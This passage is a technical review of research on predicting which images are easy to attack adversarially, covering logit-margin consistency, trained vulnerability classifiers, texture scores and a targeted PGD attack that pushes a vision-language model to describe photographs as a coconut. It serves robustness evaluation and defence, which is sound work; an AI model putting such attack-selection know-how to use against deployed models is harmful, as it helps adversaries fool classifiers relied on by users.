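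Researchers had already used the logit margin to judge such models. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compared histograms of logit margins across training methods and found that methods which give important examples more weight left many margins close to zero. It justified using the margin with a Lipschitz guarantee, which doesn't ensure that the margin correctly ranks inputs by how easily an adversary can flip them, as images A and B showed in the previous section.

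### A threshold for every budget

A model is margin-consistent if its input margins d and logit margins γ satisfy, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) if and only if γ(x₁) ≤ γ(x₂).

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a detector based on the logit margin can perfectly identify the attackable inputs at every attack budget ε if and only if the model is margin-consistent. For each ε, the attackable inputs are then exactly those with logit margins of at most some threshold λ.

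To prove the first claim, take any finite set of inputs and a budget ε, and set λ to the logit margin of the attackable input with the largest input margin. Every other attackable input has an input margin no larger than that one's, so by margin consistency its logit margin is at most λ and the threshold flags it. Every robust input has a larger input margin than any attackable input, so its logit margin is above λ and the threshold does not flag it. If no input is attackable, λ = 0 flags nothing.

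The converse follows because a single pair in the wrong order makes every threshold fail at some budget. Image A had a logit margin of 4 and an input margin of 0.01, while image B had a logit margin of 2 and an input margin of 0.04. At a budget of 0.01, A is attackable and B is robust, but any threshold high enough to catch A (at least 4) also catches B. The same argument applies to any pair that the two margins put in opposite orders. It doesn't cover pairs with equal input margins and different logit margins, which the definition also rules out even though they don't cause a detector to make errors. Such exact ties should be rare.

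The theorem covers all budgets at once, but an operator usually cares about one. At a single budget, it doesn't matter if the logit margin ranks two attackable inputs, or two robust ones, in the wrong order. Detection can therefore work better than the overall agreement in ranking suggests.

The theorem also doesn't give the value of λ. The thresholds that caught 95% of attackable images ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across the CIFAR-10 networks. An operator therefore has to find the threshold for each network by attacking a sample of images.

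### From distances between features to distances between images

The logit margin is an exact stand-in for distance in feature space only if the last layer's weight vectors are equally far apart. To check this assumption, Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their tests on most of the networks using the exact feature distance instead. On CIFAR-100 the results barely changed. On CIFAR-10 the exact distance gave a higher AUROC for 12 of 13 networks, usually by less than a percentage point. The largest improvement among the well-behaved networks was a drop in the false positive rate from 31% to 26% at 95% recall.

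They consider these differences negligible and prefer the logit margin because the exact distance requires a search over all rival classes. But the distances between weight vectors don't change after training, so they can be computed once. With ten classes, the exact distance then takes only nine divisions per image, so even a small improvement seems worth having.

The harder step is from features to pixels. They hypothesise that the feature extractor h, which is every layer except the last, behaves locally like an isometry, a map that preserves distances. Up to a scaling factor κ, this means

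‖x − x′‖ = κ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

at least in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. The closest boundary point to an image would then correspond to the closest boundary point to its features, and the input margin would be κ times the distance in feature space. For the rankings to match, κ must also be about the same around every image. This is the condition of equal sensitivity from the previous section in another form.

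To test the idea, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features and those of the closest adversarial image they could find. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't explain why adversarial training would produce such a map. In their conference slides, they rule out Lipschitz smoothness as the explanation and add that robustness doesn't imply margin consistency either.

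### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The study covers 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, including convolutional networks of several sizes and a few transformers. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attack, but Ngnawé and colleagues trained five themselves. The results below use the FAB margins described earlier, with a threshold of 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance.

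For 30 of the 32 networks, Kendall's correlation between logit margin and input margin was between 0.68 and 0.85, which means the two margins put 84% to 93% of image pairs in the same order. As a detector of attackable images, the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. At 95% recall, it wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. The logit margin still worked well when the perturbation budget was varied for one network on each dataset, although below 2/255 and above 16/255 the numbers of attackable and robust images were too unbalanced for a useful test.

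These correlations give a rough idea of how evenly sensitive the networks are. To first order, log d is log γ minus log s, where s is the local sensitivity. If log γ and log s were independent and normally distributed, a Kendall correlation of τ would imply

σ_s / σ_γ = cot(πτ/2),

where σ_s and σ_γ are the standard deviations of log s and log γ. At τ = 0.75, which is typical of the CIFAR-10 networks, log sensitivity varies about 0.4 times as much as the log of the logit margin. Real margins won't follow these distributions exactly, but the calculation shows that sensitivity can still vary appreciably in a network where the proxy works well.

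The proxy's practical value depends on how many images are attackable. The table below applies the measured false positive rates of two CIFAR-10 networks to 10,000 images. One is a small network trained with the original form of adversarial training, and it classifies 37% of images correctly under attack. The other is larger and classifies 68% correctly. The calculation counts all other images as attackable, which slightly overstates the number of attackable images because some wrongly classified images are far from the boundary.

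| | Weaker network | Stronger network |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable images | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| Robust images | 3,700 | 6,800 |
| Attackable images flagged (95%) | 5,985 | 3,040 |
| Robust images flagged | 860 | 1,220 |
| Share of flagged images that are attackable | 87% | 71% |
| Share of passed images that are attackable | 10% | 3% |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| F1 of the flag-everything baseline | 0.77 | 0.48 |

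The predictor has a higher F1 on the weaker network but is less useful there. On the stronger network, an operator who sends flagged images to a person would send 43% of all images, and more than a quarter of those would be false alarms. Using the flags to choose which images go to a slow attack or to formal verification would save 57% of that work. On the weaker network, the flags are more often correct, but they save only 32% of the work, and one in ten unflagged images is still attackable.

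The missed images are a more serious problem than the false alarms, which only waste time. An adversary who can choose which image to alter could look for attackable images with large logit margins, and those would pass the check.

### The two exceptions and a learned replacement

The logit margin worked poorly for two CIFAR-10 networks, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. By the same rough calculation as before, log sensitivity in these networks varies 2.1 and 1.2 times as much as the log of the logit margin.

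Weak robustness doesn't explain the failures. Across all the networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found no relationship between the correlation and robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Among the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, the one with a correlation of 0.43 has the third-highest robust accuracy, at 64%, and the one with the lowest robust accuracy, at 37%, has a correlation of 0.75.

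Both exceptions were trained with methods that aim to increase input margins. The network with the correlation of 0.28 comes from MMA training, which uses adversarial training to maximise these margins directly. The other comes from Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, which, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), gives priority to increasing the smallest margins. Perhaps methods that target the input margins of particular images move the boundary without changing the logits in proportion. That can't be the whole explanation, because a network from MMA training for the ℓ2 distance had a correlation of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96.

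The failures also differ between classes. Ngnawé and colleagues found that in one margin-consistent network, the correlation was strong within every class, and the logit margin showed which classes were easiest to attack. In a weakly consistent network, the correlation varied widely between classes, so a single threshold could work for some classes and fail for others, as confidence did with the digit 1.

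For the two exceptions, they trained a small network to predict the input margin from the target model's features. It has five layers of 512 units and outputs a single number, which they call a pseudo-margin. They ran FAB on 5,000 training images to get the labels, and held back 1,000 of those images for validation. The network learned by minimising the squared difference between its output and the measured margin. On test images it did much better than the logit margin:

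| Target model and score | Kendall's correlation | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| MMA training, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51% |
| Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33% |

This directly compares an output score with a trained predictor on the same target models. Since the pseudo-margin uses only the features, the features must contain information about the input margin that the logit margin loses. Unequal distances between the weight vectors account for little of this lost information. For the MMA network, using the exact feature distance raised the AUROC only from 0.675 to 0.708.

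The comparison covers only the two networks on which the logit margin had failed, so it doesn't show that trained predictors are better in general. On the other 30, the logit margin alone had an AUROC of at least 0.93. The pseudo-margin had an AUROC of 0.93 on one of the two networks and a lower one on the other. It also had an advantage, because its training labels and the test labels both came from the FAB attack. If FAB systematically overestimates the margins of certain images, a trained predictor can learn to repeat the error and get a better score as a result.

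### Other data, other distances and whole test sets

The results extend to larger images and more classes. Ngnawé and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255 and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.78 and AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96. The lowest values came from the only transformer among the five. At 95% recall, the five networks had false positive rates of 25% to 36%, higher than most of the CIFAR networks.

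For ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, at a budget of 0.5, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.80, the AUROCs 0.96 to 0.99, and the false positive rates 6% to 22%. Detection was better than under ℓ∞ but the correlations were no higher, so the improvement probably reflects where the budget falls among the margins as well as the quality of the ranking.

Margin consistency can also be used to estimate robust accuracy without attacking a whole test set. The procedure attacks a random sample of images and finds the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy. It then counts the correctly classified images in the full test set whose logit margins exceed that threshold. With 500 attacked images, the estimates were close to the accuracies that RobustBench reports, except for the two weakly consistent networks. With only 300, the average error was below two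 percentage points for most networks.

That saves less than it seems to, because a random sample alone gives a fair estimate. If a share p of all images survives attack, the share that survives in a random sample of n images differs from p by about 0.8·√(p(1 − p)/n) on average. With p = 0.5, this is 2.3 percentage points for 300 images and 1.8 for 500. Estimates based on the logit margin would have to have clearly smaller errors to justify the extra steps.

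### Limits of the evidence

All these networks were adversarially trained. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that input margins may not be meaningful for models with no accuracy under attack, since every input is then close to the boundary. A standard-trained network has no accuracy under attack at 8/255, but its input margins still differ, and an attack with a smaller budget can flip some inputs but not others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. Their ℓ∞ tests used a budget of 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the usual 8/255, so that enough images would survive a short attack. The study by Ngnawé and colleagues doesn't show whether the logit margin ranks inputs well for standard-trained networks at such small budgets.

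A second concern is neural collapse, which can occur when training continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly. The features of all images in a class then converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. If the collapse were complete, every image in a class would have the same logit margin, so the margin could not rank them. Ngnawé and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but note that collapse is never perfect in practice. They suggest that the remaining differences between an image's features and its class average indicate how far the image is from the boundary.

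In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) to see when collapse occurs. The features of both unaltered and attacked training images collapsed under the original form of adversarial training, but not under TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. The features of test images didn't collapse even with standard training, and adversarial training moved them further from collapse. Collapse is therefore a greater concern for ranking training images than for checking new inputs.

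Ngnawé and colleagues trained one network with each of those two methods and found nearly equal correlations on test images, 0.75 for the original method and 0.74 for TRADES. These results don't suggest that collapse is a problem, but a proper test would require measuring the correlation as training continues.

The labels are also uncertain because they all come from one attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that different attacks, or even different settings of the same attack, may find different distances for the same image, so they run several attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image. With up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their combination of attacks matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new networks under ℓ∞. Running that many passes on a full test set would take a long time, but it is practical for a few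 hundred images.

Labels from a weak attack can be badly wrong. In the ℓ2 tests by Huang and colleagues, 60.1% of images survived 10 steps of PGD on one transformer, but only 8.4% survived 200 steps, so at least 86% of the "robust" labels from the shorter attack were false. The labels in the margin-consistency study are unlikely to be that poor, since they gave nearly the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack. However, that check was only at 8/255, and the correlation depends on margins of every size.

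Random label errors would weaken the measured correlation, so the true one would be higher. Errors that grow with the logit margin would instead inflate the correlation. For example, if an attack works less well on images that the model classifies very confidently, it will overestimate their input margins and make the logit margin look like a better proxy than it is. Measuring a sample of images with several attacks would help to distinguish the two kinds of error.

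The input margin also measures only an image's distance from the decision boundary. Two images at the same distance can have very different amounts of space around them where the model's prediction changes. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open how much of this space surrounds an image and how the proxy performs on inputs that differ from the training data.

### Later work on margin consistency

Later studies have mostly used the idea without testing it again. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a medical application. It classifies microscope slides of lung tumours into five subtypes, using 203,226 image patches from 143 slides. The networks combine the patches from each slide into one set of features, and a linear layer computes the logits from these. Training gives more weight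 to slides with small logit margins.

As support for margin consistency, they report Kendall correlations between the logit margin and the margin in feature space of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but they report no input margins measured by attack. For a linear last layer, such a correlation tests only the equidistance assumption. If the feature margin is the exact distance from their formula, a correlation of 0.64 means that the two margins order about 18% of pairs of inputs differently because the weight vectors are unequal. Using the logit margin in place of feature distance would then be less reliable for these networks than it was for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

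The best network by Sabouri Rad and colleagues reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% with the ordinary loss. They added two further loss terms one at a time but didn't isolate the effect of the extra weight on slides with small margins, so the improvement isn't evidence for the logit margin either.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses margins to detect inputs that someone has already altered. It argues that adversarial training strengthens its guarantee by enlarging the margins of unaltered inputs. But larger margins overall don't imply that margins better rank inputs by how easily an adversary can flip them.

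A comparison with softmax confidence on the same robust networks would be more useful. Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test confidence or entropy, so their results show that the logit margin works but not whether it works better than those scores. The scores might perform differently because, as the previous section showed, images with the same confidence can have logit margins that differ by up to 2.2 with ten classes and 4.6 with a hundred. Most of the detection thresholds for CIFAR-10 were about 3 or less, and those for CIFAR-100 were between 1.4 and 3.4. Two images with the same confidence could therefore lie on opposite sides of the threshold. How often this happens depends on how the networks spread the remaining probability over the other classes.

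The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023), which tested whether softmax probabilities can estimate how likely a prediction is to survive random changes to the input, and found that they do so poorly in practice. For linear models whose decision boundaries all have weight vectors of equal length, they agree with one of the paper's better estimators, provided that the softmax temperature matches the amount of noise. The equal-length condition closely resembles the equidistance assumption behind the logit margin. But an adversary doesn't choose changes at random, and the result doesn't settle which score better predicts the outcome of an attack.

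## Classifiers trained to find attackable images

A year before the margin-consistency study, Raina and Gales compared confidence with trained classifiers as predictors of vulnerability in standard-trained image networks. The classifiers had to identify the attackable and robust images of a target model they had never seen. The trained classifier still scored highest in 8 of the 16 main comparisons, with a very large lead in a few. Raina and Gales concluded that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy" for an image's distance from the decision boundary, which is a broader conclusion than their results support.

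### How the classifier learns from attacked images

For each image and each of several seen models, the method finds the image's margin, which is the smallest ε at which FGSM changes the model's prediction. Each search needs only one backward pass, because the direction of the change is the same for every ε. Images with margins below 0.05 count as attackable for that model, and those above 0.39 as robust.

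Each seen model then gets its own vulnerability classifier. The input to this classifier is the image's encoding h, the list of numbers that the seen model computes before its final classification stage. For seen model k, the classifier is a network with one hidden layer,

p_k(x) = σ(W₁ σ(W₀ h_k(x))),

where the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and W₀ and W₁ contain the weights that training adjusts. The hidden layer has as many units as the encoding has numbers. The output p_k(x) estimates the probability that image x is attackable for model k. A second classifier of the same design estimates the probability that the image is robust.

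The method has no encodings or labels from the target model, so it combines the estimates for the M seen models:

p(x) = [(1/M) Σ_k p_k(x)]^α.

The average alone would estimate how likely the image is to be attackable for a typical model. Raina and Gales are more interested in universally attackable images, which are attackable for every seen model and for the target. Adding a model to the set can only reduce the number of such images, so they raise the average to a power α, which is at least 1 and grows with the number of seen models. With α = 2, for example, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.49.

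The exponent does not affect the published scores. Raising numbers between 0 and 1 to the same positive power leaves their order unchanged, and the best F1 over all thresholds depends only on that order. The exponent would matter to anyone reading the output as a probability.

The method averages the three classifiers' probabilities, and multiplying them instead could change how images rank. Suppose the classifiers give one image probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20, and all give another image 0.68. The first image has the higher average (0.70 versus 0.68), but the second has the higher product (0.31 versus 0.18). Multiplying seems more natural for universal attackability, since one resistant model is enough to rule it out. Raina and Gales tried it and got slightly worse results, perhaps because a single classifier's mistake can badly distort the product.

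*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which applies the same design to text, keeps the separate classifier for each seen model.

### Four test settings and two baselines

Averaging over other networks can't reveal a weakness that only the target model has. Raina and Gales therefore score each predictor in four settings, which differ in the images that count as attackable:

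| Setting | Attackable for the target model | Attackable for the three seen models |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Any number of them |
| Universal | Yes | All three |
| Specific | Yes | At most two |
| Very specific | Yes | None |

The same four settings apply to robust images. Every image that counts in the "all" setting also counts in exactly one of the universal and specific settings. An operator who wants to know whether an adversary can flip an image on the deployed model needs the "all" setting. The universal setting is relevant to an attacker who doesn't know which model is in use, or to someone looking for images that are fragile in general.

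The two baselines are the target model's confidence and the combined confidence of the three seen models. Both treat low-confidence images as attackable and high-confidence images as robust. Only target confidence uses the target model, and it needs no extra computation because the model produces it with every prediction. The other baseline and the trained classifier must each run every new image through three additional networks.

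The experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The seen models are a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, and the target is a wide ResNet that correctly classifies 96.2% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 81.6% in CIFAR-100. All four are convolutional networks. Raina and Gales set aside 10,000 of each dataset's 50,000 training images to train the vulnerability classifiers, and scored them on the 10,000 test images.

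### Results with FGSM labels

These are the best F1 scores for the wide ResNet, with FGSM margins as the ground truth. "Target" and "seen" are the two confidence baselines.

| Images to find | CIFAR-10: target | CIFAR-10: seen | CIFAR-10: classifier | CIFAR-100: target | CIFAR-100: seen | CIFAR-100: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, all | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
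| Attackable, universal | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Attackable, specific | 0.239 | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.271 |
| Attackable, very specific | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Robust, all | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust, universal | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Robust, specific | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.422 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 0.286 |
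| Robust, very specific | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.254 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.055 |

The three predictors score similarly at finding attackable images. In the "all" setting, target confidence scores best on CIFAR-10 and the classifier scores best on CIFAR-100. Raina and Gales designed the classifier for the universal setting, but even there it beats the better baseline by only 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on CIFAR-100.

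The leads of 0.010 for target confidence on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 for the classifier on CIFAR-100 are too small to interpret, because they could partly be chance. With 10,000 test images, an F1 near 0.68 has a standard error of roughly 0.005 from the selection of images alone, and retraining the classifier from different starting weights would also change its score slightly. Raina and Gales report one score for each predictor and setting, with no error bars or repeated runs.

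For universally robust images the differences are far too large to be chance. The classifier scores 0.251 on CIFAR-10, where the better baseline scores 0.090, and 0.565 on CIFAR-100, where the better baseline scores 0.074. But there are very few such images. Since no best F1 can fall below the flag-everything baseline, the lowest score F in a row for one dataset limits the share p of images to find:

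p ≤ F / (2 − F).

The study's most striking result concerns universally robust images, which by this calculation make up at most 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 1.3% of the CIFAR-100 test set, or about 150 and 130 of the 10,000 images in each.

The same bound implies that at most 0.3% of images on CIFAR-10 are attackable only for the target. All three predictors did as badly on these images as on such images in CIFAR-100.

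### Attackability is mostly shared, but robustness is not

The scores also contain information about how much the networks have in common. Take the threshold at which a predictor gets its best F1 in the "all" setting, and count its correct flags. Some of these images are universal and the rest are specific to the target. Because the universal images are a subset of all the images to find, and because the F1 at this threshold can't exceed the best universal F1,

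universal correct flags / all correct flags ≤ universal F1 / "all" F1.

The corresponding inequality holds for specific images. For attackable images on CIFAR-10, the target's confidence has a score of 0.239 in the specific setting and 0.693 in the "all" setting, so at most 35% of the images it correctly flags are specific. The rest, at least 65%, are universally attackable, and on CIFAR-100 the share is at least 69%. An image that the wide ResNet's confidence correctly marks as attackable is therefore usually attackable for the other three networks, which explains how a classifier that has never seen the target can find so many of the target's attackable images.

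For robust images on CIFAR-10, target confidence scores 0.030 in the universal setting and 0.501 in the "all" setting, so at most 6% of the robust images it correctly flags are universally robust. The rest resist FGSM on the wide ResNet but fall short of the robust threshold on at least one other network. Target confidence does badly in the universal setting because that setting also depends on three other networks, which it contains no information about. The low score therefore isn't evidence that target confidence is a poor measure of distance to the target model's own boundary.

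The classifier has the opposite weakness. Its scores for robust CIFAR-10 images, 0.435 in the "all" setting and 0.422 in the specific setting, may be no better than those from flagging every image. If they equal the flag-everything scores, 27.8% of the test images are robust for the wide ResNet, and 26.7% are robust for it but not universally robust. The difference, 1.1% of the test images, would be universally robust, which is within the 1.5% limit found above. These results are consistent with a classifier that can rank a small group of universally robust images highly but can't usefully separate the target's other robust images from the rest.

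*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that weaknesses specific to a model are hard to predict from similar models. It used pairs of surrogate models that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked whether they agreed on which adversarial examples would fool a target. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the agreement rate was 27%, and 14% for attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong class. The paper concludes that predicting whether a particular adversarial example will transfer is practically impossible, even for an adversary who knows the target's architecture and training data.

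This is consistent with the high share of universally attackable images, because two networks can both have a decision boundary close to the same photograph but in different directions. Each network can then be fooled by a small change, even if the change that fools one doesn't fool the other. A vulnerability classifier only has to predict whether the boundary is close.

### Labels from stronger attacks

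A classifier trained on FGSM margins would be of little use if it could predict only the results of FGSM. Raina and Gales therefore tested the same classifiers against margins from PGD with eight steps, using the lower thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10. The scores in the two most important settings were:

| Images to find | CIFAR-10: target | CIFAR-10: seen | CIFAR-10: classifier | CIFAR-100: target | CIFAR-100: seen | CIFAR-100: classifier |
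|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, all | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.797 | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Attackable, universal | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust, all | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.307 |
| Robust, universal | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

The classifier now has the best score for attackable images on both datasets, including in the "all" setting, where it beats target confidence by 0.103 on CIFAR-10. The confidence of the seen models, which involves no training on attacked images, beats target confidence by 0.082 in the same comparison. Most of the classifier's lead therefore seems to come from using three networks, perhaps because an average of three noisy scores is more reliable than one. Training on attacked images adds the remaining 0.021. The study does not test averaging the target's confidence with that of the seen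 models, which an operator with access to all four networks could easily do.

The results for universally robust images rest on even fewer examples. By the bound above, there are at most about 40 such images on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 30 on CIFAR-100. If there were 40 on CIFAR-10, the classifier would get its score of 0.048 by flagging 43 images and being right about two. Its CIFAR-100 score of 0.233 is stronger evidence, but it could also come from a few images. For example, if 25 images were universally robust, the classifier would get the same score by flagging 18 images and being right about five.

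In the "all" setting, both confidence baselines are better than the classifier at finding robust CIFAR-10 images, as they were with FGSM labels. The one-step attack therefore doesn't fully explain why the results differ between the two datasets.

Raina and Gales also compared the FGSM margins with those from four other attacks. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps. The Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS attacks use optimisation to search for a small change that flips the prediction. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack alters a few influential pixels instead of shifting all of them. Across the three seen models and two datasets, the Spearman correlation between the FGSM margins and each other attack's margins ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. For the saliency map attack, which is the least like FGSM, the range was 0.84 to 0.92.

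These figures suggest that a classifier trained on FGSM labels would also work for the other attacks, but Raina and Gales didn't test it on them. A rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement on rare images, because changing the ranks of 150 images out of 10,000 barely affects it. Two attacks can have a correlation of 0.9 and still have none of their most robust images in common. High correlations therefore support using FGSM labels to find attackable images, which are common, more than to find universally robust ones.

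### Is uncertainty an inadequate proxy?

The conclusion is that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for an image's distance to the target model's boundary. The fairest test of this is how well target confidence performs in the "all" setting. With FGSM labels, the result depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, target confidence scores higher than the classifier for both attackable images (0.693 against 0.683) and robust ones (0.501 against 0.435). On CIFAR-100, it scores lower for both (0.845 against 0.874, and 0.134 against 0.385).

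The best evidence against confidence as a predictor of attackability comes from CIFAR-100, where a classifier with no access to the wide ResNet found that network's robust images much better than the network's own confidence did. One possible reason is that confidence is a less precise guide to the logit margin with a hundred classes than with ten. Confidence could then be a poor predictor on CIFAR-100 even if the logit margin were a good one. Raina and Gales didn't test the logit margin or entropy as predictors of attackability in these experiments, so their results can't rule this out and show only that confidence sometimes predicts badly.

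The baselines also leave out local sensitivity, the denominator in the first-order estimate of the input margin. An operator with access to the target model can compute a gradient with one backward pass. Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) later built a predictor from gradients alone in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* combines a detector's confidence with its gradient and curvature, without any training on attack results. Comparing the classifier with the logit margin divided by the gradient norm would show whether the classifier had learned more than that ratio.

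The predictors differ in training as well as in the information they use. The classifier learned from the margins of 10,000 images on each of three networks, while confidence had no training for the task. If the encoding is the input to a network's last layer, the classifier receives everything that confidence depends on and much more. A third predictor, trained on the same labels but given only the logits, would separate the benefit of the encoding from the benefit of training. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a pseudo-margin on the features of two robust networks. Their results suggest that features contain additional information, but they didn't include this control either.

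A more serious problem is that the labels overstate robustness. A threshold of 0.39 means that FGSM can shift every pixel by 39% of the range from black to white without changing the prediction. That is about twelve times the usual budget of 8/255, and a person would easily notice it. Standard-trained networks lose almost all their accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255, so hardly any images can truly have margins above 0.39. The "robust" images are ones on which a single step in one direction fails, perhaps because the loss curves so much that the gradient at the original image points the wrong way for a long step. This kind of failure depends on the shape of a particular network's loss, which would explain why so few of the wide ResNet's robust CIFAR-10 images are robust for the other networks too.

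The eight-step PGD labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. The lowest score for attackable CIFAR-10 images in the "all" setting is 0.694, so at most 53% of the test images have a PGD margin below 0.03 on the wide ResNet. A strong attack would normally flip far more images at about that budget. Eight steps may be too few, or Raina and Gales may have attacked the normalised pixel values that networks usually receive, where 0.03 is a smaller change than on the scale from 0 to 1. If the attack was too weak, many images labelled "not attackable" have small margins, and the F1 scores measure how well a predictor identifies the images on which that attack fails.

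Weak labels can also favour one predictor over another. Attacks that fail on very confident images would make confidence look like a better predictor than it is, while the classifier can learn to reproduce FGSM's errors. It's hard to tell which effect is larger without labels from a stronger attack.

These results are consistent with the finding that the logit margin works well on most adversarially trained networks, because Raina and Gales tested a different score on standard-trained ones. They also show that other networks can help predict which images are attackable for a target model. With PGD labels, both predictors built from the seen models were better than target confidence on CIFAR-10 in the "all" setting. Someone who can't query the target model at all could reasonably use either predictor instead.

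### Predicting from the image alone

The classifier needs trained networks for the same task, and Liang and colleagues object that these are often unavailable, for example in medical imaging. They also object that a neural network's output doesn't show a person what makes an image easy to attack. Their alternative, object texture intensity, uses no classifier and no attack labels:

OTI(x) = (1/CHW) ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁.

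Here f ∗ x is the image after a Sobel filter, which finds edges, and object(x) is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The formula sums the edge strength inside the object and divides by the number of values in the image, which has C colour channels, height H and width W. A low score means that the object is small or has little texture. Liang and colleagues predict that such images are easy to attack. They argue that these images contain less evidence for their class and so lie closer to the boundary.

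They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by this score, attacked them on one network and tested the altered images on eight others. At an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the attacks succeeded 13.4% more often on the lowest-scoring tenth of images than on random images. The gain was 12.2% against six adversarially trained models, and 6.8% when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class with a budget of 16/255. Using both object size and texture worked better than using either alone.

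These gains probably overstate how well the score predicts attackability. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target model misclassifies the attacked image, even if it also misclassified the original. They say that small objects and weak textures make images difficult to classify, so part of the gain could come from ordinary errors. Testing only images that the model classified correctly before the attack would settle this. They also compared the score only with random selection and its own two components, in a single run, and not with confidence or Raina and Gales's classifier.

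A score that ignores the target model ranks images in the same order for every network, so at best it can find images that are attackable for many networks. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggest that such images are common when the networks are convolutional. It is less clear whether the same images are attackable for very different models.

Earlier work had also trained predictors on texture. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counted how often pairs of grey levels occur next to each other, in four directions, and used the counts to compute measures such as contrast and homogeneity. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with 72 texture features predicted robustness for convolutional networks with 75% accuracy.

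Arokiaraj and colleagues tested whether these methods also work for a vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 200 photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and two stages of 500 PGD steps. They tried to make the model describe each photograph as a coconut. The first stage attacked only the part of the model that processes the image, and the second attacked the whole model. They called 38 images susceptible because the first stage reached a low loss and the word "coconut" then appeared in the model's description. They called 153 resistant because the first stage didn't reach a low loss. For the other nine, the first stage reached a low loss but "coconut" didn't appear in the description.

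Object texture intensity had a correlation of −0.05 with the loss after the first stage, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The texture of the whole image had a weak correlation of −0.28. Images with more texture were easier to attack, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues would predict. The kind of object mattered more than texture. Between half and two thirds of the images of trucks and trains were susceptible, while none of the images of birds and beds were.

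Adding the 72 texture features and switching to a random forest reduced accuracy from 69% to 64%. If the task was to separate resistant images from the others, both figures are below the 76.5% accuracy of calling every image resistant. A random forest is unlikely to learn much from so many features with only 200 images, so the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence against texture than the lack of correlation.

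Arokiaraj and colleagues also trained a linear classifier that closely resembles the vulnerability classifiers of Raina and Gales. Its input is the model's encoding of the image, averaged over positions, at the point where visual information enters the language part of the model. It separated susceptible from resistant images with an AUROC of 0.630 given encodings of unaltered images, and 0.858 given encodings of attacked images. Only the lower figure measures prediction in advance, because the higher one requires running the attack first. They add that the higher figure may be partly circular, because they defined the two groups by a loss computed from the same representation.

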